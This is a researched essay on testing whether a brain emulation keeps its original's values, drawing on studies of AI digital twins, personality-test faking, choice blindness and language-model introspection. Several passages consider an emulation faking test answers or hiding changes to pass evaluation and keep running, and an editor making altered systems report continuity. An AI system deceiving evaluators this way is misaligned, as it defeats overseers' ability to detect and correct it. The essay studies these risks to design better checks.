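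Records also omit much of what was private. People delete messages, hold difficult conversations face to face and keep some thoughts to themselves, and they may be most careful to hide wishes that conflict with their public values. Other dispositions never had an occasion to show. If the lawyer never controlled anyone's money, a spotless record does not show that she is honest with money. A larger archive helps with private omissions only if she recorded her private life as thoroughly as her public one, and it does not help with untested dispositions.

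These objections seem to me decisive against rebuilding a person from ordinary records alone, at least if the copy is supposed to have her values in situations she never faced. They are much weaker against using records as a baseline. The builders of an emulation would take its structure from the brain, so they would need the records only to detect errors in the copy. Even one letter in which the lawyer refused a large donation from a tobacco company can be evidence against an emulation that would gladly have accepted the money in the same circumstances.

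### A written statement of values

The original can fill some of the remaining gaps by writing down what she values and which changes to herself she would refuse to accept. People already write advance directives about their medical treatment for a time when doctors can no longer consult them. A statement for an emulation would need more detail about character. The lawyer's might include these entries:

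| Possible change | Her verdict |
|---|---|
| Puts her own success above patients' welfare | Unacceptable in any degree |
| Hides the charity's mistakes from families | Unacceptable, unless the patient asked her to |
| Becomes more anxious | Tolerable, and likely at first |
| Becomes less tidy | Unimportant |
| Becomes more patient with her sister | Welcome |

She should describe each change in terms of actions, because "less honest" may mean something different to her than to an evaluator. She should also rank the changes, since almost everyone would call all the bad ones unacceptable if asked about them one at a time. Best-worst scaling suits this task if she compares possible changes instead of values. Repeating the exercise two weeks later would show which of her judgments are stable enough to use.

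The ranking would also help evaluators set the tolerance for each equivalence test, which can differ by direction. She might accept a rise of one standard deviation in honesty-humility but a fall of only 0.3. Strict limits require more testing, so she can set only a few. With a tolerance of 0.3 and a reliability of .88, the original and the emulation would each have to take the test at least eight times before even identical averages could establish equivalence.

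Naming a few priorities in advance also makes a change in them easier to detect. If the statement names three HEXACO facets, evaluators can apply the Bonferroni correction to those three instead of all 25. With one session each for the person and the emulation, this raises the chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation in one of the three from 7 to about 22 per cent. Evaluators can still examine the other facets, as long as they treat any changes they find there as tentative until they follow them up.

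Evaluators should report a change even if the person approves of it. If the emulation is more patient with her sister than she ever was, it may have mellowed, or someone may have made it more agreeable in general. Evaluators can't determine the cause from her approval.

The statement has the weaknesses of any self-report. She may describe the person she would like to be, and a faithful emulation would then fall short of the description, just as she did. Friends who read the draft could point out where it does not sound like her, and her lifelog could show whether she has kept to it. The statement also goes out of date. If she had written one while she was still a partner at her firm, she might well have listed a loss of ambition as the worst thing that could happen to her. A faithful emulation made from a scan two years later would fail that standard because she had lost her ambition by then.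 She should date the statement, give her reasons, and revise it shortly before the scan.

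## How closely do today's AI simulations of named people match them?

Several research groups have built AI simulations of particular people from interviews and questionnaires. These simulations are language models, like those behind chatbots, that are given facts about a person and told to answer as that person would. They are not emulations, because nothing in them comes from anyone's brain. But experiments on them are the only large ones that score how well a copy matches its original and compare that score with the original's own consistency. Emulations would need the same kind of score, and these experiments show that such scores can easily mislead.

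### A thousand people and their simulations

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances), took a 44-question Big Five test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

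In the November 2026 version of the paper, the main simulations use the language model Claude Opus 5.5. It predicted each person's answers to 150 survey questions without being given the answers it was predicting. Given only the person's age, gender, race and politics, it predicted the exact answer 60.4 per cent of the time. The interview raised this to 69.4 per cent, and the interview plus the person's other survey answers raised it to 72.8 per cent. A smaller model reached 75.2 per cent after fine-tuning (further training) on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions. People's own answers matched from one session to the next 79.5 per cent of the time.

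The extra information did not help with the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much of $5 to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were wrong by 0.27 on average, and predictions from the interview and survey by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. The simulated players tended to maximise their earnings more than real people did. The model also found a basis in the interviews for inferring someone's choice in only 5.5 per cent of cases.

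### The 85 per cent headline

The first version of the paper, in 2024, became known for its 85 per cent figure. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) explains it correctly: the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The headline of Live Science's *Just 2 hours is all it takes for AI agents to replicate* misreported this as replicating "your personality with 85% accuracy". The General Social Survey is not a personality test, and the simulations got fewer than 85 per cent of its answers right.

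The 2026 version gives raw accuracy next to the retest figure and uses a newer model. It also leaves out 27 survey questions worded almost the same as interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked while they were growing up. Including them would have raised the interview simulation's accuracy from 69.4 to 72.4 per cent.

By the old ratio, the newer simulations score higher than the originals, at 87 per cent with the interview and 92 per cent with the interview and survey. But the simulation given only demographics scores 76 per cent (60.4 / 79.5). Giving everybody the sample's most common answer to each question, without using an AI, scores 75 per cent, so most of an 85 per cent score requires no knowledge of the individual.

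Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and the interviews are not public. Both facts are reasons to want independent replication, though the revised paper does report the unflattering comparisons.

### Scoring with a floor and a ceiling

A similarity score needs a floor as well as a ceiling. The ceiling is how well the person matches herself on a retest. The floor is how well a prediction can match her without any knowledge of her as an individual. The rescaled score is the share of the distance between them that the copy covers:

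rescaled score = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the demographic simulation as the floor, the interview-and-survey simulation scores (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 65 per cent.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of ceiling | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | −6% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
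| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 77% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model's result depended on the personal records. Trained the same way on demographics alone, the model reached 62.2 per cent accuracy, a rescaled score of only 9 per cent.

A weak floor makes any copy look good. With random guessing (35 per cent) as the floor, the demographic simulation would score 57 per cent instead of 0. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, yet its average error (0.24) was more than half of the way from that of guessing the mean choice for everyone (0.28) to that of people's own retest (0.21). The mean was too weak a floor, because the single guess with the smallest average error is the median. Evaluators should use as the floor the best prediction they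 can make without individual information.

The ceiling can also mislead, because a copy can exceed it by being more predictable than the person. A person who favours one of two patients six times out of ten will agree with herself on a retest 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a copy that always gives her usual answer will agree with her 60 per cent of the time. A score above 100 per cent would suggest that an emulation had lost some of her inconsistency.

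When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against answers from the second session instead of the first, the accuracy of the interview-and-survey simulation fell from 72.8 to 70.7 per cent, while that of the demographic simulation hardly changed. The interview-and-survey simulation probably did better against the first session because the survey answers in its input also came from that session, so the same moods and misreadings affected both its input and the answers it was predicting. Scoring against the second session is fairer because the ceiling also compares answers from two occasions. It lowers the rescaled score from 65 to about 54 per cent.

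These figures are averages over many people, and a single emulation's score would be much less certain. If a perfectly faithful emulation answered the 150 questions once, its expected accuracy would be 79.5 per cent, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. The floor and ceiling are only 19.1 points apart, so the rescaled score would have a standard error of 17 points. A faithful emulation could score 70 per cent on that scale. Evaluators would need about 300 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a faithful emulation from a copy with a true accuracy of 72.8 per cent, even if they knew the ceiling exactly.

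Like a profile correlation, overall accuracy can stay high even when a few important answers change. Suppose the tax lawyer's emulation has her old ranking of values, which lowers its agreement with her from 79.5 to 20 per cent on 10 of the 150 questions. Its overall accuracy would still be about 75.5 per cent, slightly better than the best simulation in the table.

### The same people, new questions

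In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations called digital twins from questionnaires alone. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects, and withheld the answers to 88 questions from the twins for testing. At least two weeks later, the participants answered those 88 again. The twins' predictions earned partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, predicting 5 when the person answered 3 scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

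The twins' accuracy was 71.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for people's own retest and 59.2 per cent for random guessing. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins were 88 per cent as accurate as the retest. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the retest scores 100 per cent, the twins score 56 per cent. That score still doesn't show how much the twins gained from knowing the person, because its baseline is random guessing.

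Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this by inviting the same participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. They gave the language model each person's full record, only her demographics, or nothing about her at all:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
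|---|---|---|
| Full record | .748 | .197 |
| Demographics only | .746 | .145 |
| None | .734 | .080 |
| None (random answers) | .629 | .001 |

The full record made the predictions hardly any more accurate. If people's own consistency on the new questions was about 82 per cent, as in the first study, the twins closed only 17 per cent of the gap between that figure and the accuracy of a model given no information about the person. They closed about 3 per cent of the gap between that figure and the accuracy of a model given only demographics.

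Accuracy and correlation measure different things, which is why the record improved one and not the other. Suppose two people rate their sense of control at 2 and 4. One model predicts 3 for both, and another predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but the second has the better correlation because it ranks the two people correctly.

Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal records, and the records' relevance to the questions seems to explain more of this than newer models do. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without getting better overall results. In Park and colleagues' study, the interview stated or implied the answer to about 41 per cent of the survey questions. The records in the new twin studies contained much less useful information. Even a conventional statistical model, trained on the full records and actual answers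 of 650 participants, predicted other participants' answers with a correlation below .29. A close match on topics that the record covers is therefore weak evidence of a match on other topics.

### How the twins went wrong

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model given only the person's demographics. Twins were also more accurate for people who were well educated, well paid or politically moderate, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias.

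The other two distortions come from attitudes and abilities that the model seems to give every twin. One is ideological bias. Twins trusted other people more than their originals did and were more accepting of technology. The other is hyper-rationality, a tendency to know too much and reason too well. In the earlier study, 98.8 per cent of twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations. About 45 per cent of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10 per cent risk, while only 4 per cent of twins did.

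Better models and richer records reduce some of these problems. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, and adding the interview and survey closed about half of the gap to human answers on seven of them, the exception being hyper-rationality in the economic games. For example, the spread of answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread.

A brain emulation would have no obvious reason to share a language model's opinions about vaccines. But AI systems may fill in much of what a scan misses, and if they fill it in with whatever is typical, the emulation could be more like the average person than the original was. Nobody has tested this. The results from the twins at least suggest that evaluators should check whether the original's most unusual traits are weaker in the emulation.

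### Like this person, or like people in general

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, imagine shuffling the digital twins' answers so that each person is paired with somebody else's twin. This leaves the averages, the distributions and the effects of experimental treatments unchanged. A measure that shuffling doesn't change cannot show that a copy resembles its own original.

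They tested whether twins could reduce the number of people researchers need to study, a property they call statistical substitutability. In 12 reconstructed behavioural studies and one on political partisanship, twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer records helped in some respects, but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data required.

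Shuffling the predictions among people changes raw profile correlations, but perhaps not by much, because most people's profiles resemble each other. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five personality scores with the predicted scores. The average correlation was .73 for predictions from demographics, .86 for predictions from the interview and survey, and .95 for people's own retest. Despite the .73 correlation, the demographic predictions were off by 0.65 points on the five-point scale, the same error as predicting the sample's average score for everyone. Using the interview and survey reduced the error to 0.47, about halfway to the retest error of 0.30.

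*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar gap between whole profiles and individual questions. It used several language models to simulate the Twin-2K-500 participants. Correlations between the twins' answers and the participants' were medium to large across one person's answers, but mostly below .30 across people on the same question. On about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than chance. The twins also tended to overestimate low answers and underestimate high ones, which makes unusual people look more average.

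Zhang and Ma also tested whether a twin's personality score means the same as a human's. The basic requirement, configural invariance, is that the same questions group together into the same traits. The twins often met it at least partly. Metric invariance is stricter and requires each question to be as strongly related to its trait in twins as in humans. No comparison between humans and twins met this requirement, and more than half of the questions differed significantly. Equal differences in score may therefore not represent equal differences in the trait. The same could be true of an emulation, but nobody could test a single emulation for invariance, because the test requires answers from many people and many copies.

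Zhang and Ma adjusted each question for the twins' average error. This almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores, but it barely changed the correlations across people because it added no information about individuals.

Park and colleagues tested individuality more directly by comparing each simulation's answers with the person's and with those of a generic simulation given no information about her. The demographic simulation agreed with the person on only 61 per cent of answers and with the generic simulation on 75 per cent. The simulation given the interview and survey agreed with the person on 73 per cent and with the generic simulation on 64 per cent. This is good evidence that the richer simulations captured something individual.

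| Measure | Could a copy of the average person score high? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, raw or as a share of the retest | Yes | Has no floor |
| Raw profile correlation | Yes | Rewards answers that most people share |
| Match in averages or treatment effects | Yes | Unchanged by shuffling |
| Accuracy rescaled from a strong floor | No | Very noisy for one person |
| Correlation across people on each question | No | Needs many pairs and misses a constant shift |
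| Agreement with the person compared with a generic prediction | No | Doesn't show what has changed |

Evaluators with only one original and one emulation can compare the emulation's answers with the original's and with those of many living people of similar age and background, but they cannot calculate a correlation across people. If the emulation agrees with the original no more often than with these other people, it has not captured what distinguishes the original.

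### Using a simulation to test an emulation

Language-model simulations could also provide a stricter floor for testing emulations. Evaluators could give a model all the records that the builders had and ask it to predict the answers in the held-out record. If the emulation does no better than the model, its answers are no evidence that the brain scan contributed anything. With the figures for the interview-and-survey simulation, the floor would rise to 72.8 per cent. An emulation that was 75.2 per cent accurate would then have a rescaled score of 36 per cent instead of 77.

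Withholding part of the baseline gives limited protection, because a model can infer much of it from the rest. In Park and colleagues' data, a person's other survey answers stated or implied about 55 per cent of the withheld ones. The best test questions are therefore those that the original answers consistently and the simulation gets wrong. For the tax lawyer, these might concern the exceptions she makes to her own principles. Evaluators should choose the questions using the best model available at the time of the test, since builders with a better model might infer the answers.

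## Why can the emulation's own answers not settle the question?

Asking an emulation whether it has changed is the simplest test, but its answer could be wrong. If the copying worked, the emulation remembers what the original cared about and can report private thoughts that appear in no record. It might still hide a change it knows about, or sincerely fail to notice one. Somebody who altered its values might also have altered what it believes about itself. These failures need different remedies, because a method for detecting lies won't work on an emulation that believes what it says.

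### Faking

Psychologists call it faking when people deliberately describe themselves too favourably on a personality test. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Viswesvaran and Ones found that people told to look good scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than people told to be honest, and that the difference was about 0.7 when the same people answered under both instructions. People may fake less for their own benefit than they can when told to. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, found smaller differences between real job applicants and non-applicants across 33 studies.

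Applicants might simply have different personalities from other people. Hu and Connelly's *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (2021) avoided this problem by pooling 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives their main figures. Hausknecht's *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects* (2010) examined 357 candidates for supervisory jobs who took the same company's test twice.

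| Comparison | Source | Rise in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and other people | Birkeland and colleagues | 0.45 conscientiousness, 0.44 emotional stability, 0.13 openness, 0.11 extraversion |
| The same people, as applicants and at low stakes | Hu and Connelly | 0.59 conscientiousness, 0.44 extraversion |
| The same people, tested first for their own development and then for selection | Ellingson and colleagues, cited by Hausknecht | 0.26 on average |
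| Candidates retaking a test that they had failed | Hausknecht | up to 0.40 to 0.60 |

Ellingson and colleagues' comparison is the closest to an emulation's situation, because the original would have less at stake when taking the baseline test than the emulation would when tested later. But the emulation could have a much stronger motive to pass than an applicant does if the result decides whether it keeps the original's property, or even keeps running.

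Shifts of this size matter when judging one individual. If a faithful emulation exaggerates its conscientiousness by 0.59 standard deviations on a test with the HEXACO's reliability of .88, the reliable change index would flag it as changed about 23 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. If an emulation's conscientiousness had really fallen by 0.59 standard deviations, the same exaggeration would hide the fall completely.

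Advice from other people makes faking a bigger problem. *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (2011) analysed the answers of 32,311 applicants for managerial jobs at a large retailer. Over time, more of the applicants who already worked there chose only the extreme answers, 1s and 5s. External applicants showed no such increase, so a rumour about how to pass had probably spread among the staff. Applicants who failed and tried again used this trick more often and scored considerably higher.

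An emulation could fake its answers much more subtly than by choosing only 1s and 5s, which is easy to spot. It would be trying to match a particular person, faults included, and would know that person better than any applicant knows an employer's ideal. If the tax lawyer's emulation had become less honest, it would only have to describe itself the way she used to describe herself. A faithful emulation has the same motive to pass. If it has become anxious since waking up, it may hide this for fear that evaluators will mistake the anxiety for damage, so signs of faking are not in themselves evidence of an introduced change.

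### Defences against faking

Some questionnaires include a validity scale, a set of questions meant to expose faking. It uses items such as "I have never told a lie", on the assumption that anyone who claims many improbable virtues is exaggerating. According to ITB Academic Tests, using these scales to correct personality scores often doesn't make the scores more valid and can make them less valid. Questions about things that don't exist can catch people who claim to know them, but they have limited practical use, and machine-learning detectors make too many errors to justify accusing anyone. The test publisher Hogrefe accepts that such safeguards can only show when to treat answers with caution, and adds that generative AI makes faking harder to detect because it can write plausible answers for a chosen profile. An emulation with access to a language model and the original's letters would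 have the same help.

Warnings against faking work modestly. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations on average, and by 0.36 when they addressed people's ability, motivation and opportunity to fake. They worked least well in real recruitment, and their effects varied so much that every type of warning will fail in some settings. A warning can also make honest but self-critical people anxious. An emulation that fears being switched off might become even more anxious, and anxiety is one of the things evaluators want to measure.

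Forced-choice tests make people choose between statements that sound equally good, such as being a reliable team player and being an effective problem-solver. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies that used matched forced-choice and rating-scale tests. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and rating-scale scores by 0.75. For traits that the setting rewards, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99, respectively. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* reports an increase of only 0.06 for forced-choice tests, but most of its data came from one study whose supposedly low-stakes participants probably thought their answers counted.

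So forced choice clearly helps, but a shift of 0.61 is still larger than the earlier example tolerance of half a standard deviation. Best-worst scaling, the most consistent of the methods for measuring values, is a kind of forced choice. Because every "most important" comes with a "least important", the scores always add up to zero and cannot show that an emulation has come to care less about everything.

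A more basic problem is that forced choice conceals only which answer looks best. An emulation trying to match the original needs to know which answer she chose, which it may remember.

Even when people fake, their answers retain some information. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* that test scores correlated at .27 with the outcomes they should predict when little was at stake, and at .12 in matched studies with high stakes. A correlation of .12 is a poor basis for deciding whether an emulation may run a company. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, also conclude that some predictive value remains, and that many of the defences against faking have practical or statistical drawbacks.

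### A flattering baseline

The original may have flattered herself too, since she knows that people will use her baseline answers to decide whether to trust her copy. If she and the emulation exaggerate equally, the errors cancel, but if only she exaggerates, a faithful emulation will look less conscientious than she did. Hu and Connelly found a stronger faking effect in studies where people took the high-stakes test first, so it is particularly bad to test the original when the stakes are high and the emulation later when they are low.

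Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking the original for her baseline answers well before anyone decides on the emulation's rights, and by assuring her that no profile is better than another. If she admits to being untidy and short-tempered, evaluators have more traits to compare with the emulation's.

### Sincere error

An emulation that wanted to tell the truth could still be wrong about itself. Evidence that people can misreport their own values without lying comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that a result differs from what one chose. In Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people approached in a park rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues, such as whether the state should be forbidden to fight crime and terrorism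 by monitoring e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale.

The questionnaire was rigged to reverse some of the participants' answers. Some statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over versions with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, leaving the original ratings next to the reversed statements. Somebody who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also restated the position and asked whether the participant really held it.

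Participants corrected only 47 per cent of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. The analysis left out neutral ratings, which reversal does not affect. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. The accepted reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants noticed reversals of stronger ratings more often, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

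The explanations sounded genuine. Three raters read transcripts without knowing which answers the researchers had reversed, and estimated each speaker's position. Their estimates correlated at .59 with the ratings people had actually given and at .71 with the reversed ratings they had accepted. So an emulation's fluent reasons for its values are weak evidence that the original held those values.

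The participants in Hall and colleagues' experiment may still have had real convictions. People rarely have reason to suspect that a form has changed while they were holding it, and many of the statements were difficult. People are also much more likely to be wrong about a survey answer they gave five minutes ago than about a commitment that has shaped their lives. The tax lawyer would surely object to a statement that she cared nothing for patients. The experiment applies more directly to the smaller differences that a questionnaire is meant to detect, and to any interview in which an evaluator tells the emulation what the original said.

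Information about the original's answers could change the emulation's preferences as well as confuse it. Researchers at the Choice Blindness Lab report that false feedback about people's past choices changes their later preferences. An evaluator who reads the original's answers aloud and asks whether the emulation agrees might therefore make it more like her, while a false record of her answers might make it less like her. Evaluators should collect the emulation's answers before showing it any of hers.

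Unlike the people in the park, an emulation also has to compare its present values with its memory of the original's, while judging by those same present values. Suppose the lawyer's emulation has her old ranking, with achievement and power first. It remembers leaving the firm, but it may now regard that decision as a breakdown after her brother's death and its current ambition as a recovery. It may then sincerely report that it is more itself than ever. Some patients with brain disease are similarly unaware of changes that their families find obvious.

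### When the alteration includes the report

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much a sincere report of continuity is worth when an editor may have built it into the emulation. Let A be the hypothesis that the emulation has an introduced change. Then

P(A | continuity) = P(A) × a / (P(A) × a + (1 − P(A)) × f)

where P(A) is the probability of A before anyone asks, a is the chance that an emulation with an introduced change reports continuity, and f is the chance that a faithful one does. If a and f are equal, they cancel and P(A) is left exactly as it was. A probability of 10 per cent stays at 10 per cent, however moving or detailed the report is.

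If half of the changed emulations would notice, and 95 per cent of the faithful ones report continuity, the probability falls to

0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.055

or 5.5 per cent. The same rule gives the probability after a report of change:

| Changed emulations that report continuity | Faithful emulations that report continuity | Probability of an introduced change after a report of continuity | After a report of change |
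|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 50% | 70% | 7.4% | 16% |
| 100% | 95% | 10.5% | 0% |

In the last row, an editor makes every altered emulation say it is unchanged. A few faithful emulations will express doubts about themselves, as people do, so anyone who suspects such an editor should treat a confident report of continuity as slight evidence of alteration.

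In practice, evaluators would have to consider errors and deliberate alterations together. Suppose that the 10 per cent consists of an 8 per cent chance of accidental error and a 2 per cent chance of a deliberate alteration that always makes the emulation report continuity. If half of the emulations with errors would notice them, a report of continuity lowers the chance of an error to 4.4 per cent and raises the chance of a deliberate alteration to 2.2 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from error, but the report gives no protection against deliberate alteration.

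Asking the emulation again may add little evidence, because damage that prevents it from noticing a change once will probably do so again. Suppose the probability that the emulation has changed is initially 10 per cent. If each question gave a changed emulation a fresh 50 per cent chance of noticing, three reports of continuity would lower that probability to 1.6 per cent. But if the same half of changed emulations never notice, and the same 5 per cent of faithful ones always have doubts, the first report lowers it to 5.5 per cent and further reports do not change it.

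The argument shows what follows if a and f are equal, but not that they are equal. Nobody can estimate either figure now, because that would take a large number of emulations, some with known alterations and some without. Even then, the estimate would cover only the kinds of alteration that researchers had tried.

### Remembering the baseline answers

A questionnaire about habits and preferences doesn't ask the emulation whether it has changed, but the emulation's answers may still reflect its memories rather than its current values. A good copy would remember taking the baseline questionnaire, and might answer a question about honesty by recalling what the original wrote or that she thought of herself as honest. Such answers wouldn't show whether its values had changed, because an emulation can keep its memories while losing its values.

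Hausknecht found something similar among job candidates. Those who had passed the first time largely repeated their earlier profile, while those who had failed changed their answers. He expected this, since people have good reason to repeat answers that worked. Many of those who passed may have been honest both times, so his result doesn't show that they answered from memory. An emulation would have a similar reason to repeat the original's answers, since it passes, by definition, by matching the original's profile.

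Answering from memory can make a pass much weaker evidence that an emulation is unchanged. Suppose that the probability of an introduced change is 10 per cent before the test. Suppose also that 95 per cent of faithful emulations would match the baseline closely enough to pass, but only 20 per cent of changed ones would if they answered afresh. A pass then lowers the probability of a change to 2.3 per cent. If half of the changed emulations answer from memory, and so pass as often as faithful ones, a pass lowers it only to 6.3 per cent. If all of them do, it stays at 10 per cent.

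Withholding part of the baseline record from the builders doesn't solve this, because the emulation has the original's memory of creating it. Deleting that memory would itself introduce a change, and whoever deleted it would have to be trusted with the rest of the brain.

A very close match can reveal that an emulation is reciting remembered answers. In the HEXACO retest, the median correlation between a person's two sets of 100 answers was .66, so an emulation that reached .95 would probably be reproducing a record, unless the original was unusually consistent. An emulation that knew about this check could add a few errors. A safer test uses so many similar cases that nobody could remember them all, such as the 600 kidney allocation choices in Boerstler and colleagues' study. Even then, an emulation that remembered the original's general principles could apply them without sharing them.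 Tests of what the emulation does, or how fast it reacts, rely less on its description of itself, but it may be able to fake the results in other ways.

### Why it is still worth asking

An emulation's answers are still useful evidence. Accidental errors are not designed to escape notice, so an emulation that no longer enjoys music, or feels nothing when it thinks about its brother, may well notice and say so. Outsiders might not have thought to test for either change. In the second row of the table, a report of change raises the probability of an introduced change from 10 to 53 per cent, a far larger effect than a report of continuity has.

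An emulation's report that it has changed is less informative if faithful emulations often feel changed by their new circumstances. In the third row, where 30 per cent of faithful emulations say that they have changed, the probability rises only to 16 per cent. Evaluators should therefore ask what has changed and when the emulation noticed. One would expect a faithful copy to say "I worry about the power supply", but "I can't see why I left the firm" points to a particular value that evaluators can test by other means. An emulation might also invent a change, for instance to escape a contract that the original signed. Evaluators would test such a claim further, but they may stop testing if an emulation falsely reports that it has not changed.

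A faithful emulation could never clear itself by telling the truth. That is unfair to it, and a good reason not to treat a lack of proof that it is faithful as proof that it has changed, but it doesn't make the emulation's statement better evidence. A person accused of a crime is in much the same position when she says she is innocent, and the usual answer is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on her word.

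### Can altered AI systems report their alterations?

Language models are the only artificial systems that researchers have tested for the ability to describe a change in themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code. When asked about themselves, the models could give descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure". According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), this ability is unreliable unless researchers train it.

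*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) made a simpler change, fine-tuning a small model on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its answers came from a list of 50 arbitrary labels. The model then became better at predicting which label it would use, although its training included no questions about itself. The improvement may involve very little self-knowledge. According to the researchers, the model learns to treat a question about its answer as if it were the original prompt, and so produces the same label.

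An accurate report could also come from general knowledge. To rule this out, researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with a different model's predictions about it. In a study by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts did. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* set a stricter standard by testing whether a model's statements about language predicted its own internal probabilities better than a nearly identical model would. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the result was that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report.

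*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found the same problem in models that had changed. After fine-tuning, models described their own behaviour more accurately on a test of discriminatory decisions. But predictions based on the average behaviour of other models also became more accurate, because fine-tuning had made the models more typical. Their self-descriptions show greater self-knowledge only to the extent that they improved more than those predictions did. Evaluators should apply the same test to an emulation. If it says that it has become more anxious, and anyone would have predicted that of a newly emulated person, its answer adds little to the prediction.

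Researchers disagree about what should count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a minimal case in which a model correctly works out its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. They don't count a model's account of how it wrote a creative text as introspection. Critics reply that a causal link between the setting and the report isn't enough, and that the model must have privileged access, meaning it knows something about itself that an outsider couldn't find out as easily. The causal link is useful for detecting a change because it makes a and f differ. Privileged access matters if evaluators want to learn more from the emulation's report than they could from watching it.

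Some researchers train models to report how fine-tuning has changed them. In the method that *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, they fine-tune one base model into many variants, each with a known change. They then train a small add-on module that makes any of these variants answer questions about its own change, and attach it to a variant it was not trained on. In some work, a further round of training reduces the number of changes that the models invent.

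These experiments show that an artificial system can sometimes describe a change that nobody told it about. They don't show how often an emulation would do so, because a language model learned from text how people talk about themselves, while an emulation would use a copy of whatever its original used to describe themselves. Training emulations to report their changes would also be much harder to justify, because researchers would need many copies of people, each deliberately altered in a known way. Attaching the module would also alter the emulation whose faithfulness was in doubt.

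## Are behavioural tests harder to fake, and are they precise enough?

An emulation that remembers the original's questionnaire answers can repeat them. Behavioural tests score what the subject does, such as how fast she sorts words or how much money she gives away, rather than how she describes herself. According to *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study*, such tasks depend less than questionnaires on self-knowledge and the wish to look good, but they are often less reliable. Tasks differ a lot in how much they depend on these factors and in how reliable they are.

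### The Implicit Association Test

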